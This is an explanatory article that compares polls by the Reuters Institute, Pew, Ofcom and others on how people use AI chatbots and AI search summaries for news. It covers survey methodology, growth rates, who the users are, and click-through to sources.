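# How the public uses and trusts AI chatbots for news and information: what the polls show

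## What the surveys ask, and of whom

An AI chatbot is a standalone program, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that answers typed or spoken questions in ordinary language. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and other companies soon released their own. People use chatbots to write, do tasks at work, look things up and, in smaller numbers, get news. Google, Bing and South Korea's Naver use the same technology in their search engines, which can show an AI search summary, an AI-written answer above the links. Google calls its version AI Overviews. People choose to open a chatbot, but a summary can appear during an ordinary search whether or not they want it, which researchers call incidental exposure.

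Three polling programmes supply much of the evidence on how the public uses AI chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford, runs two of them: the annual Digital News Report, which covers news habits in general, and a newer series on generative AI and news. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, runs the third, which surveys US adults. Their results often look inconsistent, in large part because they poll different people and ask different questions.

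### The Digital News Report

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports on an online survey of 97,520 people in 48 countries and territories, about 2,000 in each. The polling company YouGov did the fieldwork between mid-January and the end of February.

YouGov drew quota samples from online panels of volunteers, matching each national sample to the population on age, gender and region. The Reuters Institute's *Methodology* also reports quotas for education in all but five markets and for past vote in 13. Panel members earn a small reward, which was 50 points for the 2025 British questionnaire of about 18 minutes. Because people choose to join these panels, the results have no conventional margin of error. As a rule of thumb, the institute treats differences of two percentage points or less as too small to be meaningful.

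That rule is close to what a random sample of the same size would give for small percentages. With 2,000 respondents and a true figure of 10%, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 2,000), or about 1.3 points either way, and a change between two such samples has to exceed roughly 1.9 points to be statistically significant. Near 50% the threshold is about three points, so the rule is too lenient there. It works well enough for chatbots, where most national figures are small, and a rise from 5% to 7% in a year may not reflect a real change. But the formula leaves out another error in quota samples. People who join online panels may differ from people who don't, and polling more of them doesn't correct for that.

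People who answer online surveys probably spend more time online than the general public. The Reuters Institute warns that its samples under-represent the habits of older and less affluent people, and advises treating the results as describing the online population. This matters little in Northern and Western Europe, where over 95% of people are typically online, but more in South Africa, where 78% are, and India, where 70% are.

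The samples in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa are narrower still, representing younger English speakers rather than the national population. Indians could answer in Hindi and Kenyans in Swahili, but the vast majority chose English, and in Kenya and Nigeria YouGov polled nobody over 50. Since chatbot use is heaviest among the young, these four samples probably overstate national use. They are also included in the "global" figures, which average across markets, so 2,000 English-speaking Indians count about as much as 2,000 Danes.

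For the main question on use, respondents to the 2025 British questionnaire (Reuters Institute, 2025) tick everything on a list that they have "used in the last week as a source of news". The list has twelve entries, including television bulletins, printed newspapers, podcasts, social media and "Generative AI chatbots to get news such as ChatGPT, Gemini, or Perplexity". Anyone who ticks more than one source then picks a main one. The 2026 edition reports the same weekly measure as a share of all respondents, including those who hardly follow the news.

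Chatbots first appeared among the answers in 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *Poll finds public turning to AI bots for news updates* quotes the institute's director, Mitali Mukherjee, on that year's finding that significant numbers were using them for news "for the first time". The 2024 edition had instead asked how much people had heard about AI, and how comfortable they would feel with news made mostly by AI or mostly by journalists with some help from it. Any trend in weekly use from this survey is therefore based on two readings.

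Those figures leave out AI search summaries. The Reuters Institute stresses that its usage figures are for standalone chatbots, and the list of sources in its 2025 questionnaire has no entry for search engines. Someone who reads Google's summary of a court ruling has no obvious box to tick. The question was not designed to count such readers, though a few may tick the chatbot box because it gives Gemini, Google's chatbot, as an example.

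### The Generative AI and News surveys

The institute's other series, by Richard Fletcher, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen and Felix Simon, starts with AI and then turns to news. The 2024 and 2025 surveys covered Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with about 2,000 online respondents in each country. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) adds Australia, Finland and Norway, for a total of nine countries.

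*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) gives some averages for all nine countries and others for the six with earlier data. Only the six-country averages can show change since 2024. Nearly all of the countries are rich, and the series does not cover India, Nigeria or South Korea.

Its advantage is its detailed questions, which separate deliberate use of chatbots from encounters with AI inside other services, such as search summaries. They also separate news from "getting information", a broader category that includes researching a topic, asking factual questions and seeking advice. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) also lists news separately from information-seeking.

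Respondents decide for themselves what counts as news and what counts as information. A person who asks ChatGPT why petrol prices have gone up this week could reasonably report it as news, as a factual question, or as both. The choice makes a large difference to the results, because in 2026 about four times as many people said they had used AI to get information as said they had used it for news. A poll that offers only the news category will miss a good deal of activity that an editor would call following current affairs.

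### Pew's polls of US adults

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. All of them belong to Pew's American Trends Panel, a probability panel, which means that Pew recruits members by random selection, chiefly from lists of home addresses, and nobody can volunteer. Random selection lets pollsters calculate a margin of error. For a simple random sample of 5,119, it would be at most 1.4 points either way, and the weighting that such panels need makes it somewhat larger. Of the three designs, this one has the strongest sampling, though it covers only one country.

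Pew's 2026 figures are not directly comparable with its earlier ones. Before 2026, Pew asked whether people had *ever* used an AI chatbot, and asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. The 2026 results describe current use, from "almost constantly" down to not at all. The new wording should lower the figure, if it has any effect, because someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would have counted before but might not now. Including people who hadn't heard of chatbots could raise the figure a little, since some of them may use one without knowing the word. Neither effect looks big enough to create or hide a large rise, but small changes between 2025 and 2026 can't be interpreted reliably.

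Surveys also differ in the period they cover. Gottfried and colleagues report that 13% of adults use chatbots to get news but specify no period, so this number can't be compared directly with a weekly figure from Oxford. Pew covers AI search summaries in a separate question.

### Memory, and money

All of these figures are self-reported. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), such figures can be wrong because people forget or give answers that make them look good. People also do not always know when they have encountered AI. One in ten of Pew's respondents were not sure whether they had read an AI search summary. Polls are therefore much better evidence of what people think of chatbots than of how often they use them.

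The funders include companies with an interest in the answers. Recent sponsors of the Digital News Report have included the Google News Initiative, BBC News and Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Google makes both Gemini and AI Overviews. The Thomson Reuters Foundation provides the Reuters Institute's core funding. The institute publishes its questionnaires, so anyone can check the wording for slant, and the question quoted above has no obvious slant. Pew's main funder is its parent body, The Pew Charitable Trusts.

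### How Britain got both 4% and 21%

In 2026 the *Digital News Report* put weekly use of chatbots for news in the UK at 4%, the lowest of its 48 markets. In September Ofcom's *News Report 2026* put the share of UK adults who use AI tools for news at 21%. The two surveys differ in nearly every respect that could affect these figures.

| | Digital News Report | Ofcom's News Consumption Survey |
|---|---|---|
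| Result for the UK | 4% | 21% |
| Period | Past week | Past month |
| Idea of news | Something used "as a source of news" | Broad, including news people merely come across |
| Idea of AI | Standalone chatbots | AI tools, apps or services |
| Sample | Adults aged 18 and over, online | Adults aged 16 and over, 70% online and 30% face to face |
| Fieldwork | January and February 2026 | Continuous through the year |

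Differences in the sample explain very little of the gap. Ofcom includes 16- and 17-year-olds, but they make up only about 3% of people aged 16 and over, so even very heavy use among them would add about a percentage point to its figure. Its face-to-face interviews should lower the figure and narrow the gap, because they reach people who are seldom online.

Asking about a month instead of a week explains more of the difference. Suppose half of the 4% use a chatbot for news every week and the other half are different people each week. A month has about 4.3 weeks, so the monthly figure would be 2% plus 4.3 times 2%, or roughly 11%. Even if a completely new 4% used one each week, the monthly figure would be only about 17%, so the longer period cannot explain the 21% by itself. Such complete turnover is also unlikely, because the Reuters Institute found that 38% of these users across its markets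 are "news lovers", people who follow the news at least twice a day.

The surveys also differ in what they mean by "AI". Ofcom's phrase is loose enough that a respondent might count an AI search summary, which the Digital News Report sets out to exclude. Legal Daily's *英调查称约五分之一英国成年人使用AI获取新闻* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the Ofcom results, reports separately that 13% of UK adults had used ChatGPT, a standalone chatbot, for news in the past month. The wider definition therefore accounts for at most eight of the 17 points, and probably fewer, since some of those eight points must be people who used Gemini or another chatbot that the Digital News Report would also count. The separate ChatGPT figure also suggests that Ofcom's respondents saw products by name, and people tend to remember more when shown a list of names than a single line among twelve.

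The results probably also depend a good deal on what people count as "news". Ofcom rewrote its survey in 2025 to broaden how people think about news and to pick up passive or incidental exposure. It also began asking about the past month instead of "nowadays" and moved more of the interviews online. Reported news consumption then rose on every platform. Ofcom attributes the rise to the new approach and advises caution in comparing the results with earlier years. A man who asks ChatGPT about a football injury and gets a line about the manager's sacking has come across news, but he might well answer no if asked whether he had used a chatbot as a source of news.

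Timing is a less likely explanation for the gap. Ofcom's interviews ran through the year, so growth in use could account for some of it, but the Digital News Report found no increase in Britain between 2025 and 2026.

Both numbers can therefore be right. The 4% is closer to a count of people who regularly and consciously use a chatbot for news, while the 21% includes anyone who remembers getting some news from an AI tool in a month. Ofcom's press release for the survey, *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026), describes a habit in its headline, but the 21% includes people who got news this way only once in the month. How much each difference in wording contributes can only be estimated until a survey asks the same people both questions.

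## How many people use chatbots for news and information, and how fast that is growing

Differences in wording and sampling can change a poll result from 4% to 21%, so the safest way to measure growth is to ask the same question of the same kind of sample again. The Reuters Institute has now done this three times in the six original countries of its Generative AI and News series.

| Six-country average, past week | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
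|---|---|---|---|
| Used any generative AI | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Used it to get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Used it to get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| News users per 100 information users | 27 | 25 | 24 |
| News users per 100 weekly AI users | 17 | 18 | 18 |

The percentages for 2024 and 2025 come from the Reuters Institute's 2025 report, and those for 2026 come from Simon. The last two rows are ratios of the figures in the rows above them.

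Simon gives the 38% as an average "across countries", which could mean the original six or all nine that took part in 2026. It is almost certainly the original six, because Simon compares the 38% with the earlier 24% and 11%, which cover only those countries. Even if use in the three new countries differed from use in the original six by six points, including them would change the average by only two points.

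The 2026 interviews (14 August to 28 September) took place about 14 months after the 2025 interviews (5 June to 15 July), so the 17-point rise in weekly use equals roughly 14 points a year.

### News as a fixed share of a growing habit

The published percentages are too coarsely rounded to show whether the ratio of news users to information users has changed. The ratio calculated from them falls from 27% in 2024 to 24% in 2026, but they are whole numbers, and rounding matters a lot when percentages are this small. A reported 3% could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, and a reported 11% anything from 10.5% to 11.5%, so the true ratio in 2024 was between 22% and 33%. The range is 22% to 28% for 2025 and 22% to 25% for 2026. A constant 24%, a modest fall or even a slight rise would all fit these ranges.

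Using chatbots for news is much less common than other uses, but it has grown at a similar rate. Between 2024 and 2026 it tripled, while use for getting information rose about 3.5-fold and weekly use of any kind rose a little under threefold. The gap between information and news still widened, from 8 percentage points to 18 and then 29, because information use started from a higher level. The Reuters Institute writes in the Digital News Report that chatbot use for news is growing less quickly than AI use for other purposes. That is true in percentage points, but the six-country series gives it little support in proportional terms.

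News use seems to have grown because more people use AI. In all three years, about one in six weekly AI users got news this way (last row of the table), even though people now use AI more often. Daily users rose from 7% of respondents to 16% and then 28%, according to the Reuters Institute, so more than half of weekly users now use AI daily, compared with about two in five in 2024. These are averages of different people each year, so they could hide early users taking up news while newcomers ignore it, but there is no sign that AI users as a group are becoming more likely to use it for news.

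By contrast, the share of weekly users who used AI to get information rose from 61% in 2024 to 71% and then 75%. In 2026, Simon reports, 24% of all respondents had used AI in the past week to research a topic, 20% to get advice and 18% to answer factual questions, the last up from 6% in 2024 and 11% in 2025. Some of those questions were surely about current events, but the published categories don't show how many.

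### Where news use grew

The Digital News Report covers many more countries but has data for only two years. Averaged across its 48 markets, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% in early 2025 to 10% in early 2026. The Reuters Institute traces most of the increase to parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and to Southern and Eastern Europe. Use doubled in South Korea (to 14%), Greece (to 12%) and Spain. It did not rise in the USA, the UK, France or Germany.

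Use in South Korea doubled, a rise of about seven points, which is far above the institute's two-point threshold. A finding of "no increase" is less certain. If use in a country rose from 3% to 4%, it would have grown by a third, slightly below the global rate, but a survey of 2,000 respondents a year could not reliably distinguish that from no change. The Digital News Report could therefore easily have missed growth at the average pace in Britain, where use is at 4%.

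The Reuters Institute explains the pattern by pointing to platforms, services such as social networks, search engines, video sites and news aggregators that carry other organisations' journalism. Chatbot use for news tends to be higher where people already get their news through platforms, and lower where they still go directly to news organisations. Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the Digital News Report, suggests in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that people are "building on pre-existing platform habits". Someone who reads headlines inside a search portal has already stopped visiting newspapers' own sites, so asking a chatbot is a smaller change for them than for a loyal reader of one paper.

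South Korea fits this account well. Its big search portals, such as Naver, combine search with news from many outlets, and the most common way people there use chatbots for news is to ask for the latest news. The United States fits less well. The Reuters Institute found that news organisations' own websites and apps still reach more people than social media and video networks do in only a minority of markets, all in Asia and Europe. Americans therefore have the habit of getting news through platforms, but the institute found no growth in their use of chatbots for news.

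Age may also explain part of the pattern. The younger samples in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa probably include many people who use both platforms and chatbots heavily, which would strengthen the correlation even if neither habit led to the other. Age differences matter less when tracking changes within a country, as long as the sample is drawn the same way each year. Trust in chatbots, which is closely related to use, also varies between countries. The platform explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation between countries, and researchers could test it better by following the same people as they take up chatbots.

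### Who the users are

The Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report found that 17% of people aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot for news in the past week, compared with 5% of the oldest group. Use grew fastest among those aged 25 to 34, rising four percentage points. Since the figure for everyone under 35 is 16%, the figure for 25 to 34 year olds must be about 15%.

Age groups differ more in whether they use AI at all than in whether they use it for news. In the 2025 six-country survey, the Reuters Institute found that 59% of 18- to 24-year-olds had used generative AI in the past week, compared with 20% of people aged 55 and over. For news, the figures were 8% and 5%. About one in seven of the young AI users therefore got news from it, compared with about one in four of the older ones, perhaps because older people follow the news more in general.

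Use of chatbots for news varies with interest in news as well as with age. News lovers, the Reuters Institute's most engaged group, make up 38% of those who use chatbots for news but only 22% of all respondents. Some 18% of news lovers use chatbots this way, compared with about 8% of everyone else, calculated from the same figures. Still, 62% of those who use chatbots for news are not news lovers, because far more people fall outside that group.

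Ross Arguedas suggests that use is linked to interest in news because a person has to open a chatbot and type a question, whereas news on social media often turns up unasked. Use reaches 16% among people who place themselves very far to the left and 15% among those very far to the right. The Reuters Institute explains this by interest too, as both groups tend to be more interested in news than people in the centre.

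This could limit growth, because the share of respondents who are news lovers fell from 29% in 2021 to 22% in 2026. To reach a large share of the public with news, chatbots will have to attract people who are not very interested in it, only 7% of whom now use chatbots for news.

### The United States

American polling gives the clearest evidence that use for news has kept growing since the Digital News Report's interviews ended in February 2026. Pew found that 33% of US adults had used an AI chatbot in 2024, and its February 2026 survey, reported by Gottfried and colleagues, put the share at 49%. Pew changed its wording between the two surveys, but the rise is too large for that to explain. About four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information. In the Reuters Institute's American samples, weekly use of generative AI rose from 31% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 49% in August and September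 2026. Pew's 49% includes people who use chatbots at any frequency, so its match with the Reuters Institute's figure is a coincidence.

Pew asks separately how often people get news from chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports the 2025 results, from a survey of 5,153 adults that August. Haner (2026) published the update in December in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, using interviews from the last week of August 2026.

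| US adults who get news from AI chatbots | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Often | 2% | 3% |
| Sometimes | 7% | 12% |
| Rarely | 16% | 20% |
| Never | 75% | 65% |

The share who get news from chatbots often or sometimes rose from 9% to 15%. With random samples of about 5,000, even a two-point change would probably be statistically significant. The share who ever get news from chatbots, including those who rarely do, rose from 25% to 35%. Frequent use barely changed, so most of the growth is among people who get news from chatbots occasionally.

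Gottfried and colleagues' figure of 13% for February 2026 is not comparable with the 9% and the 15%, although it falls between them. It comes from a question about what people use chatbots for, with no scale from "often" to "never". Someone who gets news from ChatGPT a few times a year would answer "rarely" in August and not be counted in the 9% or the 15%, but might have said either yes or no in February. If everyone in the "rarely" group had said yes, the 13% should be compared with the 25% of August 2025, and news use would seem to have halved in six months while chatbots were spreading. The February poll is more useful for comparing uses with one another. Its 13% for news is about a third of its figure for searching for information, a somewhat higher ratio than the quarter in the six-country series.

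In a poll before the November 2026 midterm elections, 21% of US adults told the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). This is more than the 15% who get news from chatbots at least sometimes, although elections are only one part of the news. The 21% overstates actual use, since some people who planned to use AI will not have done so, and it may include people who used search summaries rather than chatbots. But the 15% probably misses some voters who think of looking up a candidate as research rather than news.

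### "Fast rather than explosive"

The Reuters Institute describes the growth in its 2026 data as "fast rather than explosive". Chatbot use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, an increase of 43%, though because of rounding the true increase could be between 27% and 62%. At a rate of 43% a year, use would double in about two years. News podcasts, a much older format, stayed at 11% over the same period, so chatbots have almost caught up with them.

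The same change can also be described as a gain of three points. Social media and video networks gained three points as a source of news that year too, though they were already far larger. Explosive growth would add more points each year, but news use in the six-country series rose by three points both times. Rounding leaves some doubt about this, because 3.4%, 5.6% and 9.4% would be reported as 3%, 6% and 9%, yet that sequence grows by about two-thirds at each step. The pattern is clearer for weekly use of AI for any purpose, which rose by 16 points and then by 17. Its proportional growth fell from 89% to 50%, a drop too large for rounding to explain.

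Growth in the number of AI users would not by itself lead most people to get news from chatbots. If the share of weekly users who get news from them stayed at 18%, then even if everyone used AI every week, only 18% would use it for news. For that figure to rise, a larger share of users would have to start using AI for news, as has already happened with getting information.

Chatbot use for news did not increase in the USA, the UK, France or Germany in the year to February 2026. This is the strongest evidence against explosive growth, but it does not cover the months since. The USA, the UK and France make up half of the six-country series, in which average news use rose by three points between mid-2025 and the late summer of 2026. If use had stayed flat in those three countries, it would have had to rise by about six points each in Argentina, Denmark and Japan. This is possible, since Japan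 and Argentina led the growth a year earlier, but Pew's results make a rise in the United States much more likely. The share of Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes grew by two-thirds in the year to August, which is fast, although 65% still never do.

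## Whether chatbots are becoming the main way to information

A service can grow quickly and still be a minor source of information. Simon argues that AI is becoming an "information gateway", a service through which people reach news or information, whoever produced it. This could mean that people turn to chatbots first, that chatbots are replacing search engines and news sites, that people read the AI answer without going on to the source, or that AI answers now reach people who did not ask for them. The evidence is weak for some of these claims and strong for others.

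### First and main sources

Very few people put chatbots ahead of their other sources of news. The Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report found that 1% of respondents called AI their main source. Haner reports that 1% of US adults name chatbots as their preferred way of getting news. When Pew asked Americans in December 2025 where they would turn first for breaking news, 1% chose a chatbot, 36% a preferred news organisation and 28% a search engine.

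In the Digital News Report, 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week, but only about one in ten of those users relies on them as their main source. By comparison, 54% of respondents use social media and video networks for news each week and 30% use them as their main source, so more than half of their news users rely mainly on them.

Most people who get news from chatbots also get it from social media or video networks. According to the Reuters Institute, 54% of respondents use social media or video networks for news, and adding chatbots raises the total to 56%. So although 10% of respondents use chatbots for news, only about 2% use chatbots but neither of the other two, or between 1% and 3% allowing for rounding. The institute also reports that 52% of people aged 18 to 24 mainly get news from "social media, video networks, and AI chatbots". That figure is easy to misread as evidence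 about chatbots, but nearly all of it must come from social media and video networks.

Being the main source is a high standard, though, and search engines would not meet it either. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten US adults get news from search at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or check whether it is true, but that relatively few prefer it. Chatbots could also become a common way to get news without becoming the preferred one. In the same August 2026 survey, 15% of adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, far fewer than from search.

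All these questions are about news. The closest evidence on information in general is a Reuters Institute question that asked people who use chatbots for news why they do so. Of those users, 24% said a chatbot is the first place they go for most things. They make up just over 2% of all respondents, but the question leaves out everyone who uses chatbots for recipes, homework or medical questions and never for news. The share of the public that turns to a chatbot first for information must therefore be higher than 2%, but these surveys don't show how much higher.

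### Whether chatbots replace search and news

People who use AI for information say they now use search engines less, and that they also use news less, but by a smaller margin, according to Simon. This difference makes sense because people used search engines to research topics and answer factual questions. A chatbot that explains how a mortgage works competes more directly with Google than with a newspaper.

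The finding is limited evidence that chatbots are replacing search. It covers only people who use AI for information, who were 38% of respondents in the six-country series, and it relies on their memory of how often they used to search.

The Digital News Report shows a smaller shift. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of under-35s who named search as their main gateway to news fell by three percentage points, only just above the difference that the institute treats as meaningful. Among older people, the share did not change. These findings are compatible with the larger shift, because a person who now makes half as many searches may still reach most news through Google, and so give the same answer to the gateway question as last year.

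Publishers' traffic has fallen much more sharply. The analytics company Chartbeat found that visits from Google's ordinary search results to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States. Chatbots had too few users to account for a drop this large. In mid-2025, 24% of people in the six-country series used AI to get information in a given week. Even if all of them had stopped using Google during the year, and had previously clicked through to news sites as often as everyone else, traffic would have fallen by about a quarter. Most AI users presumably still use search engines.

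Google's own products are a more likely cause of much of the fall. Over the same period, the company extended AI Overviews and added AI Mode, which answers searches like a chatbot. The UCLA Anderson Review, discussing a study by Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht, suggests that Google has absorbed some chatbot-style behaviour by directly answering longer searches phrased as questions. These changes can affect traffic much faster than chatbots can because people don't have to adopt a new tool.

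But AI answers are only part of the explanation. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* also reports Chartbeat data showing a 21% fall in visits from Google Discover, a feed that suggests articles on people's phones. AI answers to searches can't directly explain that fall, because people see Discover's suggestions without searching. The head of Reach, a British newspaper publisher, told investors that its Discover traffic had fallen by 46% in the second half of 2025 because Google was favouring video and user-generated content. Interest in news has also declined, which would reduce visits from all sources.

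France could help separate these causes. According to the Reuters Institute, as of March 2026 Google had launched AI Overviews in every Digital News Report market except France. If search traffic to French publishers fell about as much as elsewhere, AI Overviews could not be the main reason for the decline. Chartbeat's worldwide and American totals don't show whether French traffic fell that much.

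### Why 4% and 42% are both correct

Publishers also want to know whether people who read an AI answer go on to the journalism behind it. The Digital News Report asked about this in 27 markets. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often click through to the original source, compared with 4% of all respondents.

The 4% figure follows from the 42% figure. In those 27 markets, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 42% of that group is 3.8% of all respondents, or 4% after rounding.

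| Always or often click through to the source | Chatbots | Search engines | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of those who use it for news | 42% | 44% | 36% |
| Share of all respondents | 4% | 19% | 17% |
| Implied share who use it for news | 9% | about 43% | about 47% |

The institute published the first two rows and the 9% in the last row. The other two figures in that row are the second row divided by the first. Chatbot users and search engine users are almost equally likely to say they click through. The gap in the second row is large because far more people use search for news.

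Some coverage has confused the share of all respondents with the share of chatbot users. PPC Land wrote that the survey had asked chatbot users about their behaviour and that only 4% of them said they always or often clicked. If that were true, regular clickers would be 4% of 9%, or fewer than one respondent in 250. The Decoder correctly gives the 4% as a share of all respondents, but its heading says that almost nobody clicks through to original sources. That is fair for the whole public, but it understates clicking among people who get news from chatbots by a factor of ten.

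The Reuters Institute advises caution in comparing the 42%, 44% and 36%, because the three groups of users are very different. An unusually large share of chatbot users are news lovers, who would probably click more than average from any service. If typical searchers moved to chatbots, the 42% figure for chatbots might well fall. The national figures are less precise because they come from small groups. In South Korea, where 56% of users say they click through regularly, about 280 respondents use chatbots for news. In Britain only about 80 do, and a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of up to 11 points either way. Even so, the difference between South Korea's 56% and Denmark's 26% is probably too large to be due to chance.

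Other surveys have found lower click-through rates. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. A lower figure for ChatGPT users in general would not be surprising, since people who want a recipe or help with a letter have less reason to open a source than people following a news story. The Reuters Institute's six-country survey, *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025), found that about a third of people who saw AI search summaries clicked through consistently, while 28% rarely or never did.

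Chatbot users also click for somewhat different reasons than search and social media users. Wanting more detail is the most common reason on every service, but a smaller share of those who click from chatbots give it (51%) than of those who click from search (59%) or social media (60%). Chatbot users are more likely to click to verify the facts (44%) or check the source (43%), according to The Decoder's report on the institute's data. Part of the remaining traffic from chatbots therefore comes from people who doubt the answer. If chatbots became more accurate, or just more trusted, some of those visits could disappear.

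### What browsing records add

People may overreport how often they click, a problem that browsing records avoid. 404 Media's *Google’s AI Is Destroying Search, the Internet, and Your Brain* describes Pew's 2025 analysis of the browsing of 900 US adults. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time, about half as often as when it showed none, Fortune (2025) reported. They were also more likely to end their browsing session. They clicked on a link inside the summary 1% of the time, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

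Fortune describes Pew's 8% as a share of users, but it is a share of visits to Google's results pages. The Digital News Report's 44% is a share of people who say they click habitually, so the two figures measure different things. Someone who clicks on one search in ten would add to Pew's figure but, if they answered accurately, would not be among the 44%.

The difference in units still can't explain a gap this wide. If the 44% clicked a link in only half of their searches, nobody else ever clicked, and everyone searched equally often, people would click in 22% of searches. That is more than Pew recorded even for searches without a summary. Either people exaggerate how often they click, or they click more when they are looking for news.

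Some evidence suggests that news searches lead to clicks more often than searches in general. The Columbia Journalism Review cites figures on Google news searches from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic. The share that ended without a click rose from 56% to nearly 69% in the year after Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, so the share with a click fell from 44% to about 31%. Both click rates are well above Pew's rates for searches of all kinds, although Similarweb's methods differ from Pew's. Self-reports about news may therefore be less inflated than Pew's study suggests.

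Neither dataset proves that the summaries caused people to click less. Google tends to show them for questions with a short answer, and people might not have clicked on a link after those searches anyway. The timing of the decline in Similarweb's data fits the launch of AI Overviews, but Google mostly keeps them off searches for breaking news, so they may not account for all of the decline.

Pew's study also covered search summaries, not standalone chatbots, so it can't confirm or refute the 42%. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that both chatbots and search engines frequently lead people to other websites, and that visits after chatbot queries are spread more evenly across sites than visits after searches. That makes it unlikely that chatbot users almost never leave the chatbot, but a visit after a chatbot session need not come from clicking a cited source.

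### AI answers people did not ask for

Far more people see AI answers in search results than get news from a chatbot. Simon reports that 57% of respondents across nine countries in the 2026 Generative AI and News survey said they had seen or engaged with an AI-generated answer or summary in search in the past week. In the six-country series, 9% had used AI for news in that time.

American figures are similar or higher. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 60% of adults said they read AI search summaries. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% saw them at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 65% a year earlier. The share who saw them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59%. These numbers don't conflict with the 57%, because seeing a summary is easier than reading one, and "at least sometimes" is a looser standard than the past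 week.

The rise from 65% to 77% may overstate how much more often search engines show summaries. Eddy suggests that summaries have become more common, that people notice them more, or both. The share who were not sure how often they saw summaries fell from 13% to 9%, which suggests that people got better at recognising them. That drop could explain up to four of the twelve points. Better recognition may explain more of the rise, because some people who used to answer "never" may also have been seeing summaries without recognising them.

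Search is the most common place to encounter AI, but the Reuters Institute found that 25% of respondents had encountered it on their devices and 21% in social media or messaging apps. It also found that 49% had come across an AI feature on a news site or app, so publishers have put AI in front of a large part of their audience.

The 57% covers AI summaries on any topic, from cooking to elections, so it doesn't measure exposure to AI summaries of news. For searches about the latest events, such as an air strike, Google generally shows its Top Stories links instead of an AI Overview. It does show Overviews for more contextual questions, such as the history of the conflict.

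### What people ask chatbots to do with news

People who deliberately use chatbots for news often want something other than headlines. Across 45 markets, the Reuters Institute found these to be the most common uses:

| Use | Share of chatbot news users |
|---|---|
| Asking follow-up questions | 42% |
| Getting the latest news | 35% |
| Summarising news | 34% |
| Judging whether a source is reliable | 33% |
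| Making news easier to understand | 30% |

Follow-up questions and click-through both come to 42%, but this is a coincidence. The two figures measure different behaviors, and the users who ask follow-up questions may not be the same ones who click through.

Only the second row clearly describes people reaching the news through a chatbot, and it amounts to 3% or 4% of all respondents. People who ask for a summary or a judgement of a source may already have an article, perhaps one a friend shared. In that case, they found the news another way and used the chatbot to help them understand or assess it. Follow-up questions are harder to classify, since they could be about a story from elsewhere or the chatbot's last answer.

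How people use chatbots for news varies by country. Asking follow-up questions was the most common use in 33 of the 45 markets, but in Canada and the UK it was getting summaries, and in Austria it was making news easier to understand. In Taiwan, where many people are used to news aggregators, people most often asked for the news itself. Judging sources ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Some people in those places seem to use chatbots to check what the press reports.

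In the 2025 six-country survey, getting the latest news was the most common use, at 54%. The two surveys cover different countries, so the fall to 35% does not show that people have stopped asking for headlines. In the 2025 survey, 48% of 18- to 24-year-olds who used AI for news had asked it to make a story easier to understand, compared with 27% of users aged 55 and over.

### Infrastructure or complement

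In the Reuters Institute's 2026 Generative AI and News report, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher argue that AI is changing from standalone tools into "information infrastructure". About half of people in the six countries surveyed now use AI weekly, and many also encounter it in search engines, phones, apps and news sites. AI therefore increasingly selects and words what people read, including people who never decided to use it. If this is right, asking people for their main source of news will miss much of AI's influence. Someone who reads a summary at the top of Google's results would probably name Google or the newspaper it cites.

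The Digital News Report describes a more modest role for chatbots. Its chapter on them takes the 1% who call AI their main source as a sign that most users add AI to their other sources rather than replace them. It describes people who use chatbots for news as "power news consumers", who already visit many outlets and platforms. Gholami and colleagues' results partly support this view. Sessions that combined a chatbot with a search engine led to substantially more browsing afterwards, while sessions with a chatbot alone led to less. But people may combine the two because they have a complicated question, which would have led them to visit many sites anyway.

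The strongest objection to the infrastructure argument is that people can encounter AI without depending on it. The 57% includes people who glanced at a summary and scrolled on to the links. The 49% who came across an AI feature on a news site were already at the source, so AI had not come between them and the publisher as a search summary does. AI agents, which carry out tasks for a person, could take over much more of the reading, but Simon reports that only 14% of respondents had used one for a real task in the past week.

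The view that chatbots complement other news sources also has a weakness, because it describes today's users, who are unusually interested in news and already have plenty of other sources. Someone with little interest in news who starts asking a chatbot about it may have no other news sources. The 12% of Digital News Report respondents who get news only from social media and video networks show that a large group can come to rely on platforms alone.

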